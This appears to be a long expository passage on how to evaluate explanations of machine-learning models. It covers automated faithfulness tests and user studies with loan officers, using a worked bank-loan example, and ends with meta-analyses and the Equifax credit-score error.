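Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *DocXEval* with models that read scanned documents using the words, their positions on the page and the image. Each type of input needs its own replacement value, so they tried different combinations of values, replacing between 10% and 80% of the input and measuring how well the model still performed. The results give researchers a reason for choosing one replacement over another, although no replacement guarantees that the altered document resembles those the model was trained on.

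### Randomizing the model's parameters

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes completely. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test in 2018. A researcher produces an explanation, replaces the model's learned parameters with random numbers, produces a second explanation for the same input, and measures how similar the two are. The researcher can randomize a neural network all at once or layer by layer.

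Suppose the bank's formula became 0.20 + 0.10J + 0.30D + 0.20H. The applicant's Shapley values would change from 0.35 to 0.10 and from 0.25 to 0.30, so the method would pass. A standard letter telling every rejected applicant that banks value a long credit history would fail, because it would stay the same.

Failing the test is strong evidence against a method, because an explanation that doesn't depend on the model's parameters can't describe what the model learned. Passing is much weaker evidence, because an explanation can change with the parameters and still be wrong. If a programming error swapped the values for J and D, the explanation would give the applicant's job 0.25 and low debt 0.35 before the change, and 0.30 and 0.10 afterwards. It would pass the test, but its values would be wrong both times. Nauta and colleagues therefore call sensitivity to the parameters necessary but not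 sufficient for correctness, and recommend several random runs in case two explanations look alike by chance.

Kindermans and colleagues devised a complementary test in which the explanation should stay the same. They shift the input data and adjust the network to cancel the shift, so its internal computation and outputs don't change. If the explanation changes anyway, it depends on something that doesn't affect the model.

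### Using data with a known answer

Researchers usually don't know a model's real reasons, so they can't check an explanation against them. One solution is to create data in which only certain features determine the answer, train a model on it, and see whether the explanation finds those features. For example, Oramas and colleagues generated pictures of flowers in which only the colour of one part distinguished the classes, then checked whether their explanations highlighted that part.

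The model must have learned the intended rule. Nauta and colleagues recommend checking that it predicts almost perfectly, since a model that predicts badly has probably learned something else. But even a model that predicts perfectly may have learned a different rule. If the bank invented 10,000 borrowers whose repayment depended only on a steady job, but everyone with a steady job had low debt and everyone else had high debt, a model could predict perfectly from debt alone. An explanation that named debt would then describe the model correctly but fail the test.

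A researcher can avoid this uncertainty by explaining a model that people can already read, such as the bank's formula. Even then there may be no single right answer, because the formula doesn't determine how an attribution method should split the 0.10 for having both a steady job and low debt. The test works best for finding clear errors, such as a high score for a feature that the formula doesn't contain.

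A method that finds the right features on artificial data may still fail on a larger or messier model. Stefanowski describes experiments by Guidotti in which rule-based methods missed some of the features in the known rules as the number of features grew. Stefanowski also notes a shortage of well-prepared datasets with known explanations, which limits how widely researchers can use this test.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

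The usual test of a surrogate is the share of cases in which it makes the same decision as the original model:

agreement = cases with the same decision / all cases

The small decision tree built earlier for the bank agrees with the formula on all eight kinds of applicant. But a surrogate that refuses everybody agrees on seven of the eight, or 87.5%, because the bank approves only one kind. High agreement can therefore be almost worthless when one decision is much more common. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a version of the test that calculates agreement separately for each decision, which would give this surrogate 100% on refusals and 0% on approvals.

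The problem is worse for a local surrogate such as LIME's. The bank refuses all four versions of the application that LIME used, so a surrogate that refused everybody would match the bank's decisions 100% of the time. Comparing the scores behind the decisions is more informative than comparing the decisions.

Researchers sometimes compare the surrogate's accuracy with the model's, but this can miss disagreements between them. If both are right about 90% of borrowers, they may still be wrong about different people and disagree on up to 20% of cases. Comparing their outputs directly shows how often they disagree.

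Even perfect agreement between a surrogate and the model doesn't show that they reach their results in the same way. Anders and colleagues proved that for any classifier, it is possible to build another that gives the same output on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated heatmaps. Some researchers therefore apply an attribution method to both the surrogate and the model and check whether it ranks the same features highest. This check helps only if the attribution method is reliable.

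### Stability under small changes

If two applicants are almost identical and the model treats them almost identically, their explanations should be similar too. A researcher can test this by adding a little noise to an input many times and finding the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

instability = largest value of (distance between explanations / distance between inputs)

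The loan example doesn't allow small changes, because each feature is either 0 or 1. If the bank instead used debt in dollars, it could raise the applicant's debt by $10 and compare the explanations. A large difference between them would suggest that the explanation depends on details that hardly affect the model's output.

This test makes sense only if the model's output stays nearly the same. If $10 of extra debt moved the applicant into a different category and changed the score, a faithful explanation should change too. Even when the score stays the same, the model can reach it for different reasons on either side of a boundary, so a sudden change in the explanation may be correct.

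A stable explanation can still be wrong. The standard letter about credit history is stable because everybody gets the same one. It fails the test in which the researcher randomizes the model's parameters, because the letter doesn't change, so it is worth running both tests. An explanation that is stable under random noise can also still be manipulated deliberately. Ghorbani and colleagues, among others, altered explanations by making small, carefully chosen changes to inputs, and in some of these attacks the prediction stayed the same.

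The bank can use deletion, surrogate agreement and stability to check the explanation it sends to this applicant. Tests that randomize the model or use artificial data check only the explanation method, because they apply it to a different model from the one that refused the loan.

### When the metrics disagree

Two reasonable metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three well-known measures. One of them, infidelity, uses an explanation to predict how much the score will fall when features change, then averages the squared errors:

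infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

In the loan example, how well an explanation does in a test depends on which changes the researcher tries. The Shapley values for J and D are 0.35 and 0.25. Occlusion, a method that covers one part of the input at a time, gives them 0.40 and 0.30, the falls in the score from removing each one alone. These add up to 0.70, but removing both features lowers the score by 0.60, which is the sum of the Shapley values.

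| Features removed in the test | Infidelity of the Shapley values | Infidelity of the one-at-a-time falls |
|---|---|---|
| J alone and D alone | 0.0025 | 0 |
| J and D together | 0 | 0.01 |

Lower is better, so each explanation has the better score in one row. The Shapley values add up to the right total but understate the effect of removing one feature. The falls measured by removing features one at a time count the shared 0.10 twice.

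The other two measures apply to explanations that pick out a few features without giving each one a score. Sufficiency is how much the model's score falls when it gets only those features, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score falls when it gets only the other features, so higher is better. The two measures can conflict when features duplicate each other. Suppose another bank's model starts at 0.20, adds 0.50 if the applicant sends a payslip or a tax return, and adds 0.10 for low debt. An applicant who sends both documents and has low debt gets 0.80.

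| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency | Score without it | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Low debt | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The payslip ranks higher on sufficiency because it produces nearly the whole score by itself. Low debt ranks higher on comprehensiveness because the tax return makes up for a missing payslip. A deletion test that removed only the payslip would wrongly suggest that proof of income didn't matter.

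Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts aren't simply measurement errors, because "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons would test that claim and how to combine the results. They think the purpose of an explanation can settle some of these choices. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to give the main reasons. Shapley values measured from the applicant with no strengths are little use for this, because both of the rejected applicant's non-zero values are positive. When the values are measured from an approved applicant, the missing credit history gets −0.10, so the bank can list it as a reason. But when they examined a procedure that a US bank had proposed for choosing such reasons, they found that the setting justified only some of the procedure's choices.

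Experiments give mixed evidence on how often metrics disagree. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the method ranked best by one metric was often ranked worst by another. Saifullah and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics on four document models and eight datasets. Several of the faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly with each other, but the researchers judged two to be unreliable, monotonicity and a version of infidelity that adds random noise.

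The results may differ partly because Saifullah and colleagues grouped the features in the same way for every method. They found that Occlusion was the most faithful method overall. However, Occlusion covers parts of the input and measures how the output changes, and many faithfulness metrics do much the same, which may give it an advantage.

A good counterfactual explanation changes the decision, stays close to the original input, alters few features and describes a realistic case that the person could reach. Stefanowski notes that some of these criteria conflict and that many methods directly optimize the same criteria researchers later use to judge them. In earlier work, Stefanowski's team generated counterfactuals with several methods and discarded any counterfactual that another one matched or beat on every criterion, which shortens the list but may still leave more than one.

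### When the methods disagree

Explanation methods can also give different scores for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. *XAI-Units* (2025) cites it as a reason for needing reliable tests and mentions a detailed study of LIME and SHAP. The loan example already has four sets of scores for one applicant:

| Method | J | D | H | Area in the deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
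| LIME | 0.37 | 0.27 | None | 0.37 |
| Gradient | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Shapley, compared with no strengths | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Shapley, compared with an approved applicant | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.58 |

The deletion test gives the first three the same area because they rank the features in the same order. It gives the last one a much worse result, even though those values correctly explain the gap between 0.80 and 0.90. J and D tie in the last one, so its area is the average for the two orders that put H first. The test replaces missing features with zeros, so explanations that also use zero as their starting point score better.

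The scores in this table differ because the methods measure different things. In a real model, they may also differ because of random sampling, a poor approximation or a mistake in the code. Researchers can investigate by giving the methods the same baseline and running them several times. If the scores still differ, the methods may be measuring different things.

Some researchers treat agreement between explanation methods as evidence that the explanations are correct. Dembinsky and colleagues found 19 papers that introduced tests of this kind, often using SHAP as the standard. But methods that share an assumption can make the same error. If two methods both create unrealistic applicants by switching off features, their agreement may reflect only how the model treats such applicants.

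### Plausibility mistaken for faithfulness

A common way to score a heatmap is to compare it with an outline a person has drawn around the object in the photo. This tests whether the explanation matches human expectations, but the model may not have used the object at all. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a bad classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. For that classifier, a heatmap that correctly highlighted the snow would score lower than one that wrongly highlighted the animal.

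The same could happen at the bank if loan officers labelled low debt as the most important fact. An explanation that ranked the steady job first would score lower, even though the job counts for more in the formula. The test would be measuring whether the officers' ranking matches the formula's weights.

This problem affects the largest group of metrics in the VXAI review, those that compare explanations with a "ground truth" in the data. Of the 119 papers behind that group, 69 used human annotations and 50 used artificial data. Only the artificial data can test faithfulness, and only if the model learned the rule the data was designed to teach. Researchers often score a written explanation by how many words or phrases it shares with a human-written text. This rewards a model for sounding like a person, even if the explanation doesn't match how the model reached its output.

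Comparisons with human annotations can still be useful. If a medical model is accurate and its heatmap has passed a test of faithfulness, but the heatmap highlights the edge of the X-ray instead of the lungs, the mismatch suggests that the model has learned a shortcut. Without that test, the mismatch might come from an error in the heatmap.

### The case for and against automated tests

Automated tests need few resources and can be repeated. Changing a few settings of an explanation method can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than researchers could show to participants. Automated tests also let researchers drop a bad method before asking people to evaluate it.

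Jacovi and Goldberg make a stronger argument, that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who worry that user studies favour simple explanations that match what people expect over ones that describe the model more accurately. A computer can test an explanation without people by changing the model or its input and measuring what happens.

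The main argument against relying on these tests is that an explanation may score well without being useful. A list of two features is short, but the applicant may not understand it. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that automated measures of brevity and plausibility cannot replace studies of whether people find an explanation clear or helpful. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments with people to show that a proxy works before researchers depend on it. The VXAI review offers no such evidence for most of the 41 groups.

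Because there are so many metrics, a team can also make a mediocre method look good by trying ten and publishing only the best three results. Optimizing a method for a metric causes a similar problem, because the method will tend to score well on it even if its explanations are no better. Researchers can reduce both risks by choosing their metrics in advance, including at least one that the method didn't optimize, and reporting every result alongside that of a random explanation.

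Automated tests are therefore better at ruling out explanations than at approving them. If an explanation stays the same when the model's parameters are replaced with random values, the bank shouldn't use it, however much customers like it. If an explanation passes all five tests, the bank has good reason to try it on loan officers and applicants, but doesn't yet know whether it will help them.

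## Testing an explanation with people

The bank can test whether its explanations help by running an experiment in which only some loan officers get them. Suh and colleagues and other reviewers found that few papers on explainable AI report any test with people. Many of the tests that exist can't show whether the explanations helped.

### Designing a study of loan officers

The participants should be the people who will use the explanations. For the bank, these are its loan officers, or its applicants if the explanations are meant to tell them what to change. Online crowdworkers are cheaper to recruit, but they may respond differently. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from the AI than other participants did.

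The task should be as close as possible to the real one. Officers could decide on past applications, and the bank could check their decisions against whether the borrowers later repaid. The bank knows this only for people who received a loan, so it should use applications it approved before it introduced the model, including some the model would have refused. Each file should contain everything an officer normally sees, such as a letter from the applicant's employer. If officers saw only the three facts in the formula, they would have little chance of noticing when the model was wrong.

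Some researchers instead use forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output. This tests whether people understand the model, but not whether they make good decisions. A loan officer who could predict the applicant's 0.80 would understand the formula but might be no better at judging who will repay.

The bank also needs the right comparisons. It could divide its officers at random into four groups:

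| Group | What officers see besides the application |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Recommendation only | The score and "approve" or "refuse" |
| Placebo | The same, plus text that looks like an explanation but gives no reasons |
| Explanation | The same, plus the Shapley values |

Comparing the explanation group with the group that had no AI would measure the combined effect of the model and the explanation. To find out what the explanation adds, the bank has to compare the explanation group with a group that sees only the recommendation.

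Even that comparison may be too easy a test. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) complain that most XAI studies only survey users about the difference between the new explanations and no explanation, and they expect any explanation to look better than none. The placebo group controls for this. Its officers might read, "The system compared this application with the bank's records before calculating the score", in the same layout as the real explanation. If they do as well as the officers who saw the Shapley values, the values themselves didn't help. The extra text may have made officers slow down, or made the system look more careful.

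Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran a large experiment with a placebo of this kind. Feature attributions gave people only a marginal benefit and in some cases led to worse decisions.

Another design reveals the information in stages. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a study that used it to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation. At the bank, an officer would first decide alone, then revise the decision if they wished after seeing the recommendation, and again after seeing the explanation. The bank would need fewer officers and could see which step changed someone's mind. However, people may be reluctant to change a decision they have already made, so this design might underestimate the effect of the explanation.

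Finally, the bank has to measure what officers do as well as what they think. Suppose each officer decides on 100 applications, and the model's recommendation is right for 80 of them. The averages might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Followed the model when it was right (of 80) | Followed it when it was wrong (of 20) | Correct decisions | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
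| No AI | – | – | 73 | – |
| Recommendation only | 68 | 10 | 78 | 4.5 |
| Placebo | 70 | 12 | 78 | 5.1 |
| Explanation | 73 | 14 | 79 | 5.6 |

The number of correct decisions comes from

correct decisions = right recommendations followed + wrong recommendations overruled

For the explanation group, this is 73 + (20 − 14) = 79.

Adding explanations to the model's recommendations led to one more correct decision, and officers who saw the explanations also followed four more wrong recommendations. If the bank had compared the explanations only with no AI, it would have credited them with six extra correct decisions. If it had asked only about trust, it would have concluded that they worked very well. The model alone would have got 80 decisions right.

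An effect this small is hard to detect. Researchers usually express the size of an effect as

d = difference between two groups' averages / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual officers differ from one another. A common rule of thumb for the number of participants is

participants per group ≈ 16 / d²

If two groups of bank officers average 78 and 79 correct decisions, with a standard deviation of 10, the effect size is d = 0.1. The bank would need about 1,600 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. For an effect of d = 0.5, it would need only 64 in each group. A study with 20 people in each group would therefore probably miss a small benefit, so finding no effect would not show that the explanations were useless.

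### How researchers run these studies

Most published studies fall well short of this design. In the 607 papers that Pičulin and colleagues analysed, most of the user studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. The test conditions also bore little resemblance to those in which real users would see the explanations. Pičulin and colleagues argue for higher standards, so they have a reason to emphasize the failings, but other reviews have found similar problems.

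Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looked for experiments that measured how well people did a task with explanations, and found 235 articles that seemed suitable. At least 82 of them (35%) had no control group of people who worked without AI or with AI but no explanations. Haag excluded these, and others for different reasons, which left 27.

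Many user studies also don't measure the outcome that matters most to the bank, which is how well people perform together with the AI. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues classified 97 papers by what their user studies measured, allowing more than one label for each. Only about 20 papers measured this joint performance, while 31 measured trust, 25 tested people's understanding, and 22 asked people how well they understood.

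Researchers also often test explanations that they designed themselves. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps, drawn from 52 publications. In 27 of those publications, the user study was an add-on to a technical innovation. Researchers who built a method have less reason to include a placebo explanation that might perform as well.

Peters and Carman criticize researchers in the field for not justifying their sample sizes and for generalizing too far beyond the people they tested. Different people may need different explanations, so a result from one group may not apply to another. A study of twenty loan officers at one American bank, for example, is weak evidence about loan officers in a country with different lending customs, and weaker evidence about users in general. Many of these studies are also fairly new. Of the 220 papers Peters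 and Carman found, only one was from 2017 and 84 were from 2021.

In health care, a paper that appears to test explanations on people often turns out not to have done so. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues searched five databases and read 274 healthcare papers that had passed their earlier screening. They kept 82. Here is why they rejected the other 192:

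| Reason | Papers |
|---|---|
| No user study | 84 |
| Did not evaluate the explanation | 39 |
| Left out details of the study that the review needed | 19 |
| A person played the part of the AI | 19 |
| Participants lacked relevant knowledge | 18 |
| No AI component | 12 |
| Not peer-reviewed | 1 |

The 39 papers that didn't evaluate the explanation are easy to misread. If doctors liked a program that included explanations, that doesn't show the explanations were good. The 18 papers with unsuitable participants included cases where people without medical training evaluated breast cancer predictions.

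Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues rejected studies in which a person played the AI, because a person might not reproduce the limitations of real models and explanation methods. But not all of the rejected papers were bad research. Researchers who simulate an AI know exactly how it makes its decisions, so they can control how accurate the explanations are.

### Cancer imaging

Even in cancer imaging, where the stakes are high, researchers often report no validation of their explanations. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies, published from 2017 to 2024, that used explainable AI on CT, MRI, ultrasound and other scans. Researchers reported some validation of the explanations in 193 studies (52%) and none in the other 178.

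| Validation | Studies | Share of all 371 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by experts or users | 104 | 28% |
| A mixture of methods | 74 | 20% |
| Quantitative metrics | 10 | 3% |
| Comparison with clinical knowledge | 8 | 2% |
| None reported | 178 | 48% |

The numbers add up to slightly more than 371 because a few studies belong in more than one category.

Even the figure of 52% overstates how much testing was done, because experts typically judged only whether an explanation looked plausible. For example, a radiologist might confirm that a heatmap highlights the tumour. This doesn't test whether the heatmap is faithful to the model. It doesn't test usefulness either, because the radiologist may approve of the heatmap without making better diagnoses. To test usefulness, researchers would need to have radiologists read scans with and without heatmaps and compare how many cancers they missed.

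The 10 studies with quantitative metrics are no stronger. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that the metrics mostly measured the accuracy of the model's predictions, not the quality of its explanations. A model can recognize tumours very accurately even when the heatmaps meant to explain its predictions are misleading.

Although SHAP was a popular method, fewer than a third of the studies that used it had experts compare its explanations with clinical reasoning. Researchers also rarely used validation results to improve their models. They usually added and checked the explanations after they had finished building the model.

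About 77% of mammography studies and 72% of ultrasound studies reported validation, compared with 45% for CT and 43% for MRI. Fotopoulos and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to adapt their tests to each type of scan and to how doctors use it.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

A meta-analysis converts the results of many experiments to a common scale, such as the *d* above, and combines them. Haag's meta-analysis is the most direct evidence on the bank's question because it compares people who received both AI predictions and explanations with people who received only predictions.

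| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations vs no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations vs AI without | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If the standard deviation were 10 correct decisions per 100, the AI and its explanations together would add about five correct decisions per 100. The explanations would account for about one of those five, or half of one if the bank relied only on the best studies.

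Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits from explanations, which is a reason to doubt even the small effect. Haag rated this risk by checking, for instance, whether the researchers had assigned participants to groups properly and whether they had dropped participants afterwards. Without the four studies at high risk, the overall effect fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero.

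The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation fits the task. A counterfactual may help someone exploring how to change an outcome but be of no use to someone who has to classify cases quickly.

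This is plausible, but Haag's data give it only limited support. About half of the variation between the 68 results was more than chance would produce, and five unusual results accounted for most of that excess. After Haag removed those five, the rest varied little and the average effect was still only 0.10. Most of the experiments are therefore consistent with a small benefit, rather than with large benefits on some tasks and harm on others.

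Haag's results also cover only tasks with right and wrong answers, and only explanations that people saw while deciding. They leave out explanations that teach officers something they can use later and those that help a developer find a fault in the model.

An older meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), also found that explanations made no significant difference. It covered 106 experiments, mostly on decisions. People with AI did better than people alone (an effect of 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations and more into questions such as how to divide work between people and AI. This evidence on explanations is less direct than Haag's, because it compares experiments that may also have differed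 in other ways.

They illustrate the importance of people's own skill with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the bank may gain more from giving its officers better information about applicants than from improving the explanations.

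*AutoAnalysis*, the same team's newer study, covers generative AI and draws on almost entirely different papers. It found a similar overall pattern, in which people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). But this time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation.

The two results are hard to compare. A language model's explanation often contains facts and arguments that can help a person solve the problem, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues' result also measures how much people improved over working without AI, so it doesn't isolate what the explanation added. They call it exploratory because experiments with explanations may have differed from those without them in several ways. AI agents also did the searching, reading and coding, and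 the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each step.

### Trust and reliance on wrong answers

Explanations affect people's opinions more consistently than their decisions. Rong and colleagues found that explanations made people feel they understood a model better, but tests of that understanding gave mixed results. About half the studies of trust found no positive effect. Explanations also did not make systems seem fairer, which matters to a bank that hopes giving reasons will make applicants more willing to accept a refusal.

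In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They argue for systems that deserve trust, and do not treat more trust as a success in itself. In the invented results above, trust rose from 4.5 to 5.6 while officers became more likely to follow the model's mistakes.

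Real experiments have found the same problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), some participants saw only an AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. Participants relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong, and this difference was clearest among those who saw only the prediction. Explanations increased reliance, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, so decisions were no more accurate overall. The participants who saw the most persuasive explanations took much longer to decide.

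*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations in ordinary language improved appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its advice into one recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split the advice into parts. Despite this average improvement, the study found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

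An explanation can improve decisions without making people better at spotting mistakes. Suppose it leads the bank's officers to follow an additional 5% of the model's recommendations, whether right or wrong. They would follow 4 more of the 80 right ones and 1 more of the 20 wrong ones, a net gain of 3 correct decisions. If the model were right only half the time, the gains and losses would cancel out. The benefit would come entirely from the model's accuracy, and the bank could get it more simply by telling officers to overrule the model less often.

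Explanations don't always have this effect. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which explanations increased reliance whether or not the AI was right, and others in which they reduced overreliance and improved decisions. The bank therefore needs to count right and wrong recommendations separately, as in the table of invented results.

### Pleasing explanations and faithful ones

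The objection that user studies reward pleasing explanations over faithful ones applies most clearly to satisfaction surveys. A rejected loan applicant might prefer a false explanation about the size of the loan to a list of Shapley values, and a developer who relied on such surveys would gradually learn to produce convincing explanations rather than faithful ones.

Automated tests can show whether an explanation matches the model, while user studies can show whether it helps someone. According to Baer and colleagues, an explanation can help people understand a model only if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning and people can learn from it. Researchers have studied the first condition extensively but have done little to test the second.

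Baer and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 participants and a simulated AI that sorted line graphs into two classes. The AI based each decision on one stretch of the line, which a heatmap was meant to highlight. Some participants saw heatmaps that were entirely correct, while others saw heatmaps that overlapped with the right stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then had to predict its answers for 20 more. The task was artificial so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge or recognize what was in a picture.

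Participants predicted what the AI would do less accurately with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. Their accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So a large loss of faithfulness made the AI harder to understand, but a method that scores slightly higher on a faithfulness metric may be no more useful to people. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants did much better than guessing.

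The results also support the objection to relying on people's opinions. Participants' ratings matched how well they predicted what the AI would do only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so the ratings were a poor guide to understanding when the explanations were flawed. Accurate predictions didn't prove understanding either, because some participants predicted the AI well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used.

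Earlier evidence is mixed on whether more faithful explanations help people. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially people who weren't experts. But Colin and colleagues found no clear link between an explanation's faithfulness score and how well people could predict an image model's output. On some datasets, people predicted less accurately with the more faithful explanations. That study compared different explanation methods, whose heatmaps also varied in complexity, so faithfulness may not have caused the differences in accuracy.

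When the two tests favour different explanations, which one to use depends on what the explanation is for. If the bank owes the applicant the real reasons for a refusal, a false explanation is unacceptable however much people like it. If the aim is to help officers make better decisions, a rough explanation might be good enough, as long as the bank measures those decisions and officers know the explanation is rough.

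## Why most methods explain a model and not the system around it

The applicant whom the bank refused at 0.80 does have a long credit history. The bank's software requested the applicant's record from a credit bureau, but the connection failed. The software enters 0 for any missing value, so the model received H = 0. With the correct value, the score would have been 0.90 and the bank would have approved the loan.

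Here are four explanations that the bank could have given:

| Method | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with no strengths | The job added 0.35 and low debt added 0.25. Credit history added nothing. |
| Shapley values, compared with an approved applicant | The lack of a long credit history cost 0.10. |
| Counterfactual | With a long credit history, you would have got the loan. |
| Rule | If there is no long credit history, refuse. |

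All four are faithful to the model, but none gives the cause of the refusal. The first gives no weight to the one fact that was wrong. Following the counterfactual, the applicant would try to get something they already have. Automated tests wouldn't expose the problem either, and the first set of values gets the best possible area in the deletion test. The methods and the tests all start from the input J = 1, D = 1, H = 0, but the error happened before the model received that input.

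The whole decision has an extra step:

approve if f(p(r)) ≥ 0.85

Here *r* is everything the bank received, including the failed reply, and *p* is the software that turns *r* into J, D and H. An explanation of *f* can't include the failed connection, because *p* has already replaced it with an ordinary-looking 0. A counterfactual about *r* could include it: "If the credit bureau had replied, we would have approved your loan."

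Nauta and colleagues apply the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to models trained on flawed data, whose explanations can look absurd even when they are faithful to the model. The bank's model was trained on sound data but received one wrong input, so the explanation looks sensible to everyone except the applicant.

Explanations of the model can still help someone find the error. An applicant who reads that a long credit history would have been enough may call the bank and object, but a loan officer who sees only the file has no reason to doubt the 0 in it.

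### Wrong inputs in real credit scores

Something similar happened in the United States in March and April 2022, when the credit bureau Equifax sent lenders inaccurate scores because of a coding error. According to an anonymous industry source in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Credit Scores Glitch Still Being Analyzed*, the error may have affected values including the "age of oldest tradeline", how long someone has had their oldest credit account. That is close to H in the loan example. Equifax reportedly told lenders that the underlying credit data was unaffected, so the fault lay somewhere between the records and the scores.

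Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people had their scores shift by 25 points or more, and that a shift did not necessarily change a lender's decision. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later ordered the company to pay $15 million, partly because of the flawed code. In August 2026 a judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement that may cover about 4 million people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026). Equifax denies breaking the law.

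The regulator's order, CFPB (2025), also describes how Equifax responded when people disputed errors in their credit files. Some of its letters stated both that the disputed information was accurate and that the company had deleted it. About 50,000 people received letters that gave the wrong outcome for their bankruptcy cases. These letters were explanations too, but no method for explaining a scoring model would have found the mistakes in them.

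### Explaining a value that software filled in

Imputation means filling in missing values. It is usually more careful than the bank's rule, and might estimate a missing credit history from the records of similar applicants. Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai warned in *The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) that an explanation can be only as good as the data behind it, and that acting on an explanation based on imputed values may be unsafe.

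*Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) measured how much imputation changes Shapley values. In one comparison, the average squared error in the values rose from 0.005 to 0.041 as the share of missing data rose from 20% to 80%. Different imputation methods could also lead to very different conclusions about which features mattered.

Counterfactuals have received less attention. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) identifies only one approach designed for missing data, by Kanamori and colleagues, which looks for changes that would work under several plausible replacement values. The bank could likewise check whether its decision holds under several plausible values. This applicant's result depends entirely on the missing value, so the bank should try to get it before explaining the decision.

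To do this, the bank has to know that the value is missing. Its software would need to record every value it filled in and pass that record to whoever produces the explanation.

### What the Lund review counted

*The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a scoping review from Lund University in Sweden, examines where in a machine-learning system researchers use explanations. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the work of building such systems and keeping them running. The reviewers divided this work into data handling, model development and deployment, and split these phases into 19 topics, such as missing data, clustering and monitoring.

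The reviewers searched Google Scholar for papers from 2020 to 2025, combining words like "explainable" with terms for each topic, and screened the first ten pages of results for each query. They kept 219 peer-reviewed papers. As is usual in a scoping review, they did not assess the quality of the studies.

These approximate totals come from counting the papers listed under each topic. The deployment figure is 219 minus the totals for the other two phases.

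| Phase | Topics | Papers | Share | Papers per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data handling | 9 | 87 | 40% | 10 |
| Model development | 3 | 21 | 10% | 7 |
| Deployment | 7 | 111 | 51% | 16 |

The search affected these numbers, because it had about three times as many chances to find papers for a phase with nine topics as for a phase with three. Data handling has about four times as many papers as model development, but only about 1.4 times as many per topic. Clustering alone accounts for 25 papers, more than all of model development.

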